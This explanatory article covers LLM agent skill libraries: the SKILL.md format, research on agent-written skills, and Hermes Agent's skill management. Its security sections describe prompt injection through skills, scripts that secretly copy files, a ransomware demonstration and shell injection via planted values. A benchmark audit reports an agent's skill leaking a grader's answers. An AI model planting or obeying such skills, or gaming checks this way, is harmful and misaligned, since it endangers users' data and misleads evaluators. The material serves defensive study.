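# Skill libraries for LLM agents: self-written and imported skills, and how they are enabled, run and audited

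## What an agent skill is and how an agent loads and runs it

An agent skill is a folder of files that a language-model agent loads for a particular kind of task. A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a request, calls for an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues until the task is done. Every skill contains one file called SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary language. Many skills also include scripts the agent can run and reference files it can read. All the skills available to one agent or organisation form its skill library.

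Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format on 16 October 2025. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. A new employee may know accounting well but not know how the office closes its books.

On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the Agent Skills format as an open standard, which any company may build into its own agents. Nine days earlier, the Linux Foundation had announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a neutral home for such projects, with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Agent Skills as one of four new projects. Products had already adopted the format by then. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, on the format's own site, lists 33 products that read skills, including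 Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, VS Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and links to setup instructions for all but one.

### The file

Here is an invented SKILL.md for an agent that prepares expense reports.

```
---
name: expense-summary
description: Totals a CSV file of expenses by category and writes a
  one-page summary. Use when the user asks for an expense report.
license: Apache-2.0
metadata:
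  author: finance-team
  version: "1.2"
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3:*)
---

# Expense summary

1. If the user has not named a month, ask for it.
2. Run `python3 scripts/total.py <file>` to add up costs by category.
3. If any amount is not in euros, read references/currencies.md first.
4. Write at most one page, with the largest category at the top.
```

The lines between the two rows of hyphens are the header, written in YAML, a plain-text notation for labelled values. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires two fields, a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and single hyphens) and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should say what the skill does and when to use it.

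Four more fields are optional. The `license` field gives the terms of use. The `compatibility` field, which the example leaves out, lists requirements such as network access. The `metadata` field holds any labels the author wants to add. The `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the author wants the agent to use without asking first, and the specification marks it as experimental.

The instructions come below the header, and the format sets no rules for them. By convention, code goes in a subfolder called scripts, further documentation in references, and templates or data in assets.

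The specification takes a few minutes to read, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified" the day after its release. The allowed-tools field is one example. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, found that Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the Agent SDK, ignores it. A person deciding whether to install a skill therefore cannot tell from its file whether the field will have any effect.

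### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee has this skill installed and asks the agent for September's expense report from a file called costs.csv.

When a session starts, before the user types anything, the agent searches certain folders for subfolders that contain SKILL.md. *How to add skills support to your agent*, Agent Skills' guide for developers of agent products, lists the user's current project and home directory as the two usual places to search. Some products also add skills that an administrator has deployed or that ship with the agent. If a project skill and a user skill share a name, the project's version overrides the user's. Code downloaded from a stranger can therefore include skills that override the user's own. The guide suggests that products load project skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, but a product can skip that check and still conform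 to the format.

The agent then adds the name and description of each enabled skill to the model's context, the text the model can read as it works. Each entry takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). This catalogue should omit skills the user has disabled, so that the model doesn't waste turns trying to load them.

In most products, the model then chooses which skill to use, without a keyword rule for matching requests to skills. Li, Wu and colleagues write this choice as a function *r*(*q*, *m*), where *q* is the request and *m* is a skill's name and description; the value is 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not. The model computes *r* by reading *q* and *m*, not by running fixed code. The skill's author writes *m*, so an author who wants a skill to run often can write a description that fits many requests. A user can also bypass this choice by typing the skill's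 name as a command.

In this case the description fits, so the model opens SKILL.md with either its ordinary file-reading tool or a special activation tool. An activation tool lets the product's developer ask for the user's consent and record that the skill was loaded. The whole body of the file then enters the context. Agent Skills recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines.

Step 3 of the instructions mentions a second file, references/currencies.md. The model opens that file if costs.csv contains dollar amounts, but not if every amount is in euros. Anthropic built its skill for PDF documents the same way, putting the instructions for filling in forms in a separate file that the model opens only when there is a form to fill in.

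This staged loading is called progressive disclosure, and it saves tokens. Twenty installed skills take up at most about 2,000 tokens at the start of a session, whereas loading all their instruction files in full would take up 100,000 if each were at the recommended maximum length.

Then the model writes the command that runs the script, with costs.csv in place of the placeholder. The host program (Claude Code, for example) passes the command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell runs the script. Anthropic argues that a script gives the same result every time and costs far less than having the model do the same work token by token.

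The host program captures what the script prints and inserts it into the model's context (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*). The model writes its one-page summary from those printed totals and doesn't need to read the script. If total.py also copied the employee's files to another computer and printed only the totals, the model would have no sign of the copying.

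### Tools, memories and plugins

A tool is a single operation with fixed inputs and outputs, such as a web search or a file write. The expense skill uses two tools, one to read files and one to run commands, and specifies the order of the steps and the conditions for taking them. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine that makes several such calls. Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes MCP as the source of the connection and skills as the source of the expertise.

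A memory, in the sense that matters here, records what happened or what is true: this employee's August report was late, say, or this company uses euros. A skill records how to do something. Jiang and colleagues call it procedural memory, a term from cognitive psychology, and define a skill formally as

*S* = (*C*, π, *T*, *R*),

where *C* is the condition under which the skill applies, π the procedure, *T* the condition for stopping, and *R* the interface through which an agent or another program calls it. A SKILL.md file fills these places unevenly. The description serves as *C*, the instructions and scripts are π, and the name is a very thin *R*. No field corresponds to *T*, so an author who wants a stopping rule has to write it into the instructions and rely on the model to follow it.

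A plugin is an installable bundle that can contain skills, tools, server connections and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. According to Weights & Biases' *Anthropic introduces Agent Skills*, Claude Code users can install skills as plugins from a marketplace or copy a skill folder into a directory on their own machine. A rule that covers only plugins therefore doesn't apply to skills copied by hand.

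The ChatGPT Plugins of 2023 and 2024 differed from agent skills. Each plugin described a remote service whose code ran on the provider's servers, and the plugin had to pass a review before it appeared in OpenAI's store.

### Who writes a skill

An imported skill comes from outside the organisation, through a registry, a repository or a web address. A locally written skill comes from someone inside the organisation. A self-written skill is one the agent produces from its own runs or from material somebody gave it. Agents were writing their own skills before the SKILL.md format existed. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, kept a library of programs it had written. Anthropic encouraged self-written skills from the start of the format. Its engineers advised users working on a task with Claude to ask it to turn its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill, and they hoped that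 agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

Many skills have mixed authorship. A person corrects the agent's draft, or the agent rewrites an imported skill after it has failed. Authors also copy from one another. Li, Guo and colleagues grouped the skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry, by similarity and found 2,538 clusters of near-copies. About a fifth of these clusters contained skills from different authors.

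A skill's file is poor evidence of where the skill came from, because the author label shown in the example is optional and can contain any text. A reliable record of the skill's provenance (who wrote it, where it came from and how it has changed) has to come from outside the file.

### Two facts about security

A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, which here includes the employee's request, the text of SKILL.md, the contents of costs.csv and the output of the script. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text that an agent reads as data makes it act on instructions its user did not give. The injection is indirect when an attacker plants the text in material that the agent will process later, such as a web page or an e-mail.

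Li, Wu and colleagues compare skills, which carry instructions and data through a single channel, with databases, which once had a similar weakness. A parameterised database query sends the command and the values through separate channels, so a value typed by a stranger can never become part of the command.

A harmful instruction is also harder to recognise in a skill file than in an invoice, because instructions are out of place in an invoice but make up almost all of a SKILL.md. Li, Wu and colleagues go further and argue that an activated skill has the authority of the product's operator, which ranks above the user's. The specification contains no such rule, and they acknowledge that models differ in how they resolve a conflict between a skill and a user's request. Experiments are needed to determine how often models obey harmful instructions in a skill.

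Scripts in a skill usually run with the user's privileges. A script that an employee's agent starts can open any file the employee can open, including stored passwords and keys, and can usually send what it finds over the network. This access varies by product. On Anthropic's API, a skill runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, while in Claude Code the same skill runs with full local privileges. Claude Code has since added isolation modes that users can turn on.

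User approval does little to narrow this access. Li, Wu and colleagues note that a user who reads a skill's description and approves it expects the skill to take only the actions declared in its header, but the skill can take any action open to the agent. The approval carries over to later sessions. It also still applies after the skill's files are edited, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its contents. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers used a skill to run live ransomware after a single approval.

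### Six stages in the life of a skill

Li, Wu and colleagues divide a skill's life into four phases, from creation to execution. Jiang and colleagues use seven stages, several of which concern how an agent discovers and refines its own procedures. For comparing controls, it is more useful to separate review from enabling, since different people may be responsible for them, and to make later changes a separate stage.

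| Stage | What happens | What the format provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creation or import | An agent, a colleague or an outsider writes the folder, or someone copies it in | Optional author and version labels, which nobody has to verify |
| Review | A person or a scanner examines the files | A validation tool that checks the header and the naming rules |
| Enabling | Someone makes the skill available to the agent | No switch in the specification; the developer guide advises hiding disabled skills |
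| Selection | The model matches a request to a description, or the user calls the skill by name | The name and description |
| Execution | The model follows the instructions, reads files and runs scripts | The experimental allowed-tools field |
| Change or removal | A person or an agent edits, replaces or deletes the folder | An optional version label, with no field for a content hash (a fingerprint of a file's exact bytes) |

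In practice, the stages often happen together. When a person copies a skill's folder into a directory that the agent searches, they import and enable the skill without any review. Editing a skill does not necessarily trigger a new review either. Agent Skills allows products to read SKILL.md from disk each time the model activates the skill, and in products that do this, an edit takes effect at the next use. When a registry withdraws a skill, the copies that people have already downloaded remain installed.

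### Where ordinary package risks end

Skills inherit much of the trouble that software packages have had for years with untrustworthy and outdated code. Li, Guo and colleagues tried to separate these inherited problems from the new ones. They excluded malware and studied honest mistakes in all 48,682 skills that ClawHub held in March 2026, reviewing by hand each of the 3,428 cases that their four main detectors flagged. They assumed an attacker who cannot modify the skill and controls only some of the content that the agent will process. In their running example, a travel skill has the agent fill in a city name, and the attacker has put a command where the city should be.

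They mark five exposure points. Two of them carry over from ordinary packages.

The first is a dependency (an outside library that the skill needs) with a publicly known vulnerability. Of the 3,128 skills whose dependencies could be resolved to exact versions, 1,555 had at least one such dependency, and in 78.3% of those a vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. The danger is much smaller than these counts suggest, because input from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555.

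The second is a flaw in the skill's own script, typically that it pastes an argument into a command without checking it. They confirmed 315 skills with such a flaw. They reproduced 22 such flaws in a sandbox, and 21 led to a working attack, so a registry with limited time should check for these flaws before old libraries.

The agent-specific risks begin with the third exposure point, installation commands written into SKILL.md. The host program does not run a skill's installer automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md whenever it uses the skill and may issue the commands it finds. By one estimate, about 910 skills have a risky installation command in SKILL.md, while about 40 have one in the installer. A scanner built for packages checks installers, so it would miss most of these skills.

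The fourth is a password or key that a script prints. An ordinary program would print it to a screen or log file, but a skill's output enters the model's context, where any later prompt injection in the same conversation can extract it. Confirmed cases were rare, with 22 found and perhaps 125 more estimated from a sample.

The fifth exposure point is the agent's own shell, where an attack can work even if the skill has no flaw. The model copies the attacker's "city" into the command line, and the shell runs the command hidden in it before the skill starts. In a test with a live agent on 200 flagged skills, the planted command ran in 97 cases, and in 95 of those the agent had put it unprotected into its own command line. When the researchers repeated the 97 cases, the command ran in 92 with the shell and in 10 with a tool that passes arguments directly to a program without using a shell.

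The agent in that test ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the 48.5% success rate is weak evidence about current products. Li, Guo and colleagues tried the larger gpt-4o on only five skills, and it refused values that were recognisably code. They expect a stronger model to still pass values that look like an ordinary date or web address. They would put the defence in the host program, where replacing the shell tool reduced the number of successful attacks without changing any skill.

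## Voyager and SkillsBench: whether skills that agents write for themselves help

Experts take time to write skills by hand, so an agent that could write useful skills from its own work would save much of that time. Several research groups have measured whether such skills raise an agent's success rate, and their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in whether the agent writes the skill before or after doing the task, and whether anything checks the skill before it is added to the library.

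### Voyager: keeping the programs that worked

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. The agent used GPT-4 without retraining it. It stored what it learned in a library of small programs with names such as `craftStoneShovel` and `combatZombieWithSword`.

In each cycle, GPT-4 is first prompted to propose a task that suits the agent's surroundings, inventory and past successes. It then writes a program for the task, and the system runs the program in the game. If something goes wrong, GPT-4 receives the error as text, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks or that no item called an acacia axe exists, and revises the program. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, reads the agent's state, judges whether the task is complete and suggests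 a fix if it isn't. The system adds a program to the library only after the critic has passed it. If no program passes within four rounds of writing, the agent moves on to another task.

Voyager stores each program under an embedding of its description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, the cheaper GPT-3.5 drafts a general plan, and the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest to that plan and the latest feedback from the game. GPT-4 can call those programs in the next program it writes, so it can build complex skills from simple ones.

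Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. Wang and colleagues disabled its parts one at a time. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%, and giving the tasks in random order cut it by 93%. The critic both checks skills and decides when the agent may go on to the next task, so the 73% drop doesn't measure the value of checking alone.

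Removing the library made little difference for the early tools. The agent took 7 rounds to make wooden tools without the library and 6 with it, and it made stone tools slightly sooner without it. The difference was larger for iron tools, which took 29 rounds without the library and 21 with it. Only the full system made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

A separate test isolated the library's effect better. The agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to complete four tasks it had never seen. With its old library it completed every task in all three runs, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed one of its three attempts at a diamond pickaxe. AutoGPT, another GPT-4 agent, had failed every attempt at these tasks. When given the library, it succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts. Three runs per task is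 a small sample, but the programs clearly had some use outside the situations that produced them.

Minecraft suits this method unusually well. A failed attempt does little harm, and the agent's exact inventory can be read from the game, which makes most successes easy to confirm. Even so, the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

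### SkillsBench: writing the skill before doing the task

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests how much skills help agents with professional work. Its 87 tasks span eight domains and include estimating flood risk, reading hedge-fund filings and scheduling a factory. Each task runs in its own container, and a script checks whether the agent passed. The latest version covers 18 combinations of a model and a host program, with three runs of every task under each condition. Human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

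Those gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. Reviewers admitted only tasks that become much easier with a skill, and SkillsBench took its skills from the top quarter by quality. The chosen skills average 10.1 on its 12-point quality scale, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Even so, the pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed or replaced a method the model was already better at.

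The developers tested self-written skills on three of the combinations, using two sessions per task. In the first session, an agent received the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. They told the agent to write skills for this type of task and not to solve the task itself. In the second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills installed but without access to the first agent's reasoning.

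| Host program and model | No skill | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents scored lower with self-written skills than with no skill, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Between 3 and 8 of the 261 planned runs are missing for each agent, but counting every missing run as a pass would shrink these gaps by at most about 3 points.

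In their survey, Jiang and colleagues report a much smaller average loss, 1.3 points, citing the February 2026 version of the benchmark. The current version supersedes that figure. Because the benchmark has changed, the difference between the two figures is not evidence that agents have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found 79 in common, some with new instructions, skills or environments. Scores from papers that used different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

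The developers read a small number of run records, chosen for their extreme results, to find out why the self-written skills failed. The most common problem was that agents didn't use the skills. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never listed, opened or mentioned them, so their content cannot explain how those runs ended. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one trial, writing skills could displace work on the task itself. On a 3D model conversion task, the first agent produced and verified a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade solving the task. It was still writing SKILL.md when the record ended.

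Other skills were used but were wrong. One task asked for the mass of a scanned object. The agent wrote a skill with a script that assumed the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and converted them accordingly. In two later runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude, although every other step was right. The human-written skill for the same task warned against assuming millimetres. However, this example is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten days after these runs the developers changed the checking script to accept the millimetre reading as well.

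The clearest success in the audit was also suspect. On a task about a web page whose layout jumps around, agents passed every run with the self-written skill and none with the human-written one. The first agent had written the skill inside the grading environment. The file named the exact components at fault and the identifiers the checking script looks for, so it effectively gave away the answers to that one task.

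None of this contradicts Voyager, which saved a program after it had worked. The agents in *SkillsBench* had to describe a procedure they had been told not to carry out, and nothing tested the description before another agent relied on it. The benchmark gives good reason to avoid skills written in advance, but it is much weaker evidence about skills distilled from successful work.

### MUSE-Autoskill: what the missing tasks do to the comparison

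In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that second approach on 75 tasks from the same benchmark. Their agent, developed at ByteDance and running on GPT-5.5, first attempted each task without skills. If the attempt produced a usable record, the agent turned it into a SKILL.md file, sometimes with scripts and tests. The researchers then gave each skill back to the agent and ran the same task five more times.

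In the paper's best-known comparison, the agent's own skills score 85.24% and human ones 81.17%, but this covers only the 47 tasks for which the agent produced a skill. On all 75 tasks, human skills score higher, at 59.67% against 53.42%.

Without skills, the agent's published average was 46.95% across all 75 tasks and 74.92% on the 47 covered tasks. Both averages work out to 35.2 tasks' worth of success, so the agent must have scored about zero on the other 28. The same calculation gives a score of about 24% on those 28 tasks with human-written skills.

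| Tasks | No skill | Agent's own skills | Human skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 with a self-written skill | 74.92% | 85.24% | 81.17% |
| 28 without one (calculated) | about 0% | 0% by the scoring rule | about 24% |
| All 75 | 46.95% | 53.42% | 59.67% |

The selection therefore removes the tasks where human skills matter most. A human expert can write a skill for work the agent never gets right, but an agent that learns only from its successes cannot. On the 47 remaining tasks, the agent was already succeeding three times in four, and its own skills added 10.3 points, compared with 6.3 for human skills. Combining the two, with the agent's own skill where one existed and a human skill everywhere else, would have scored about 62% on these figures, slightly above human skills alone.

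Even the result on the covered tasks makes the self-written skills look somewhat better than they are, because each was tested on the task that produced it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they inspected all 50 skill packages. None contained the expected answers, but some had fixed file names, folder paths or numerical ranges left over from the original run. These details help when the agent repeats the task but may mislead it on a variant. On one heating-control task, the skill recorded a calibration routine that had worked once, and the success rate dropped from 80% to 20% when the agent reused it.

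A second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, groups 100 cases into 20 kinds of task. The agent scored 43% on it without skills, 48% with its own skills and 72% with human-written ones. Codex and Claude Code, running on the same model, also gained more from human-written skills: Codex gained 29 points from them and 1 from its own, and Claude Code gained 30 and 4.

If a skill's package includes tests, MUSE-Autoskill also requires the agent to make them pass in a sandbox before the library registers the skill. Only 8% of the packages in the experiment included tests, and 90% consisted of a SKILL.md file alone. For those, the system used weaker checks, such as whether the procedure matched the run it came from. The first attempt at the task was therefore the main filter, and the unit tests can account for little of the gain.

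On tasks that a skill covered, the median run used 499,000 tokens with the agent's own skill and 579,000 without, and took 435 seconds instead of 729. Writing a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens, so a skill has to be used about five times before it saves more tokens than it took to write. Not every agent saved tokens. Codex finished faster with its own skills, but its median token use rose from 325,000 to 922,000.

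### SELM: keeping skills that prove useful

A library that only grows will collect skills that were lucky once. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, address this by giving every skill two scores. Confidence goes up or down by one when a model that reviews recent runs votes for or against the skill. Utility tracks how well the agent did on the tasks for which it retrieved the skill. After each batch of tasks the system updates utility as

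*u* ← (1 − α)*u* + α*r̄*,

where *r̄* is the average score on those tasks, from 0 to 1, and α is 0.4 by default. A skill with a utility of 0.70 whose next tasks average 0.20 falls to 0.50, and a second such batch takes it to 0.38. A skill that the agent doesn't retrieve keeps its score, so a procedure needed once a year can survive the months between.

To choose skills for a task, the system first narrows the library to general skills and those in the task's category. It then ranks them by a weighted sum of relevance to the task (40%) and utility (60%), and loads the top three. If a skill's utility drops below a threshold or its confidence falls below zero, the system moves it to what the paper calls a graveyard and rejects any new skill with the same name.

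Every proposed change to the library also has to pass a validation gate. The system runs the changed library on tasks reserved for validation and keeps the change only if the average score improves. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.5% with the full system. Without the gate it scored 42.5%, the largest drop from removing any component. The same model scored 44.3% with no skills, so an agent that kept editing its library without validation did no better than one with no library. Removing the utility score lowered the result to 46.3%, and removing the graveyard lowered it to 50.4%.

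Hu and colleagues also recorded how one library developed with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Adding five skills doubled the library to ten but left accuracy on the reserved tasks at 17.5%. In the next round the system added two skills and voted down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. The history of one library isn't enough to separate the effect of the additions from that of the votes, but it shows that a library can double in size without improving accuracy.

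Their baselines are also relevant to the losses in *SkillsBench*. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill in a single attempt and never revised it. Placing that skill directly in the same model's prompt raised the share of SkillsBench tasks fully solved from 31.5% to 34.5%, so an unrevised skill can evidently help a little. This gain is consistent with the audit's finding that agents often ignored the skills in their folders, since a skill in the prompt can't go unread. The full system solved 50.7% of the tasks.

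SELM's comparison with human skills is less informative because its human baseline was one expert-written document for a whole benchmark, whereas SkillsBench supplies separate skills for each task. The utility score counts the result of every task for which the agent retrieved a skill, whether or not the skill contributed, so a useless skill retrieved mainly for easy tasks will score high. Detecting such a skill requires comparing runs with and without it.

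### Larger libraries and wrong choices

All these systems depend on the agent finding the right skill, and a growing library makes that harder. The MUSE-Autoskill experiment largely avoided this problem by giving the agent each skill for the task it came from. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) studied the problem on 84 SkillsBench tasks, running each condition three times per task. In the easiest condition, the agent had the curated skills and an explicit instruction to load all of them. In the next, the agent chose which to load, and in a third, the curated skills were mixed with irrelevant ones. In the hardest conditions, the agent had to search a collection of 34,000 skills and take the top five results, with or without the curated skills in the collection.

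Performance dropped substantially across the first three conditions, even though the right skills were available in all three. Part of the benefit measured with hand-picked skills therefore disappears when the agent has to choose them itself. Loading more skills does not solve this problem. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, chose to load skills in 86% of cases, far more often than the other models, but this did not improve its results.

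Too many relevant skills may also reduce the benefit. In *SkillsBench*, tasks that came with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained 10.1. *SkillsBench* suggests that the extra material adds overhead or conflicting guidance. It didn't vary the number of skills on the same task, so the tasks with four or more skills may have differed in other ways, although their pass rates without skills were similar.

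An agent that writes its own skills adds more with every success, so its library keeps growing unless something removes them. Voyager showed the model at most five programs at a time but had no rule for removing old ones. SELM caps the active library at 30 skills. MUSE-Autoskill can merge skills that overlap and remove those that keep failing or go unused. Removing unused skills carries a risk that SELM avoids, because a skill may go unused only because the task it is for is rare.

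### How many runs a fair test takes

Deciding which skills to remove, or which to accept, requires knowing whether they work, and that takes more runs than most systems spend. Suppose an agent succeeds at some kind of task half the time, and a new skill would raise the rate to 60%. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

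Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives *z*₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives *z*₂ = 0.84. The first factor is 7.85, the second is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the divisor is 0.01. The test therefore needs about 385 runs with the skill and 385 without it.

One successful run is very weak evidence by comparison. An agent would succeed 50% of the time with a useless skill and 60% of the time with the useful one, so one success should raise an even-odds belief that the skill works to only about 55%. Large effects take far fewer runs to confirm. Detecting a rise from 50% to 90% takes about 17 runs in each group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes more than 1,500.

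Some of the published gains could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues highlight a cruise-control task on which the agent went from two successes in five runs to five in five. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the skill had no effect. They also report a rise from one in five to five in five on a data-processing task. The probability for that rise is just under the conventional threshold of one in twenty, before any allowance for their having picked the task out of 47. Averages over many tasks are far more reliable, but the 5-point gain on SkillLearnBench rests on 100 runs per condition, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the runs are treated as independent. By the same rough calculation, the 8.1-point loss for Claude Code in *SkillsBench* is about the smallest that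 261 runs per condition can distinguish from chance, and the losses for the other two agents are larger than that minimum.

Few organisations will run 770 trials for one skill. At MUSE-Autoskill's median token use, the trials would consume roughly 415 million tokens, more than a thousand times as many as writing the skill takes. SELM's gate needs fewer trials because it tests a change to the whole library at once, but a harmful skill can be accepted alongside several good ones. Another option is to keep recording results after a skill goes into use, and to leave it out of a random share of tasks for comparison.

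### Where self-writing works

Either way, someone or something has to judge whether each of hundreds of runs succeeded. An automatic check makes this practical. Without one, the agent has to judge its own work, and any failures it wrongly judges successful will be saved in its skills.

Self-written skills therefore suit work that recurs, that the agent already sometimes gets right, and whose result a program can check. The expense report from the previous section partly qualifies, because a program can compare the totals with the company's ledger but can't easily check whether the one-page summary emphasises the right things. For work that the agent never gets right, the results on the 28 uncovered tasks favour a skill written by a person.

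Who writes the check also matters. If an agent believes that a scan is in millimetres, it will probably write tests that assume millimetres, and its skill will pass them. An independent check can catch that mistake. But if the agent can see the check, it may write a skill that does nothing except pass it, as happened with the jumping web page, so acceptance tests should use tasks the agent hasn't seen.

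A skill can pass tests of whether it works and still be unsafe. The expense skill with a file-copying script, imagined in the previous section, would pass every test of the totals, and a library that ranks skills by measured usefulness would promote it. An attacker who can tamper with the agent's experience may be able to plant such a skill without writing the file.

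## Hermes Agent: one library for self-written and imported skills

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent from Nous Research that people run in a terminal, as a desktop app or through a messaging service such as Slack or Telegram. It can also run scheduled jobs unattended. According to the *Skills System* page of its documentation, Hermes keeps its skills in one main folder, `~/.hermes/skills/`. The folder holds skills that came with the program, skills from public registries and skills the agent wrote, and the agent can modify or delete any of them.

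The model finds and loads skills in the folder the same way, whoever wrote them. Hermes scans every skill that a user installs from a registry or web address and can block the installation, but by default it saves the agent's own skills without a scan or anyone's approval.

### What prompts the agent to save a skill

Hermes's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in each session, includes a request to record any nontrivial workflow. In practice, the agent does this after working out a series of steps worth repeating, finding a way past errors, or being corrected by the user. The model decides for itself which workflows are worth saving. Unlike Voyager, Hermes doesn't first require a second model to confirm that the task succeeded.

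The model manages skills with a tool named `skill_manage`, which lets it create a skill, patch one passage, rewrite the whole SKILL.md, delete the skill, and add or remove supporting files. An automatic check warns the model if a SKILL.md exceeds about 24,000 characters or reads like a log of incidents, but it never blocks the change.

Nous Research wants skills to contain "lessons, not logs". Each pitfall should appear as a general rule with a clause explaining it, without dates, quoted chat or an account of what went wrong. This keeps skills short, but a reviewer reading the finished file can't tell whether a rule came from the user's correction, a failed command or a web page that the agent had read.

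*Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a hands-on test in the CodeCut newsletter, describes the agent saving a skill even though the request didn't mention skills. The tester ran Hermes on qwen3-coder:30b, a model small enough for a laptop, and told it to debug a machine-learning script until the script printed an accuracy. After 14 tool calls the script ran, and the agent reported that it had also saved a skill for cleaning data. The accuracy was 1.0, but the original script measured accuracy on the same rows it had trained on, so the score is little evidence that the saved procedure is good.

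A user can also ask for a skill with the command `/learn`, followed by a folder, a web address, pasted notes or a description of what the agent has just done. The agent writes a skill from this material. For a whole book, it writes a short SKILL.md containing an index, plus a separate reference file for each chapter or topic.

Outside material can bypass the import checks through `/learn`. If a user installs a SKILL.md from a web address, Hermes scans the file and records the address. If the user runs `/learn` on a web page instead, the agent writes its own version and saves it with `skill_manage`, under the looser rules for self-written skills.

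### The background review and the curator

About every ten turns, a background copy of the agent reviews recent work and may create or change skills. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, this review can patch, rewrite or add files to any skill it learns from, including skills that the user wrote by hand or imported. The purpose is to put each lesson in the skill that governs the task.

Another background process, the curator, keeps unused skills from piling up. It starts once seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. Ordinary code, not a model, marks skills as stale after a period without use and later moves them to an archive folder. One command restores an archived skill. The curator skips skills that the user has pinned or that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused.

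The documentation gives conflicting time limits for this process. Under the listed default settings, the curator marks a skill stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, but a later passage on the same page gives 30 and 90 days. Nous Research's Korean version of the page also gives 30 and 90, and CodeCut saw the same limits when it checked the program's status. The Korean page describes an earlier design of the curator, so 30 and 90 are probably the old defaults. Under the new limits, Hermes would archive a skill needed every two months between uses, whereas under the old ones it would only mark the skill stale. Users can check the limits on their own installation with `hermes curator status`.

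If the user turns on consolidation, a model also reads the skills and merges those that overlap. Hermes backs up the library first, because this pass rewrites skills and typically takes 50 to 100 model calls. In CodeCut's trial run, the model proposed merging three data-cleaning skills into the one the agent had saved after its debugging task.

### What the created_by field records

By default, the curator manages only skills whose entry in a usage file has `created_by` set to `agent`. Despite its name, this field is set by a rule other than authorship.

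| How the skill came about | `created_by` | Can the curator archive it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The background review created it | `agent` | Yes |
| The agent wrote it during a conversation | `learn` | No |
| A person wrote it by hand | empty | No |
| A person wrote it and later handed it to the curator | `agent` | Yes |

A skill that a person wrote and handed over with `hermes curator adopt` therefore has the same field value as one that the background review created. Nous Research tells users to read the field as a policy on whether automatic maintenance may archive the skill. The command changes that policy but does not show who wrote the skill.

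The developers chose not to infer authorship from how the agent uses a skill. Even thousands of patches would prove only that the agent maintains a skill, not that the agent wrote it, because Hermes often edits people's skills for them. A wrong inference could cause a program to archive a skill that a person had written by hand.

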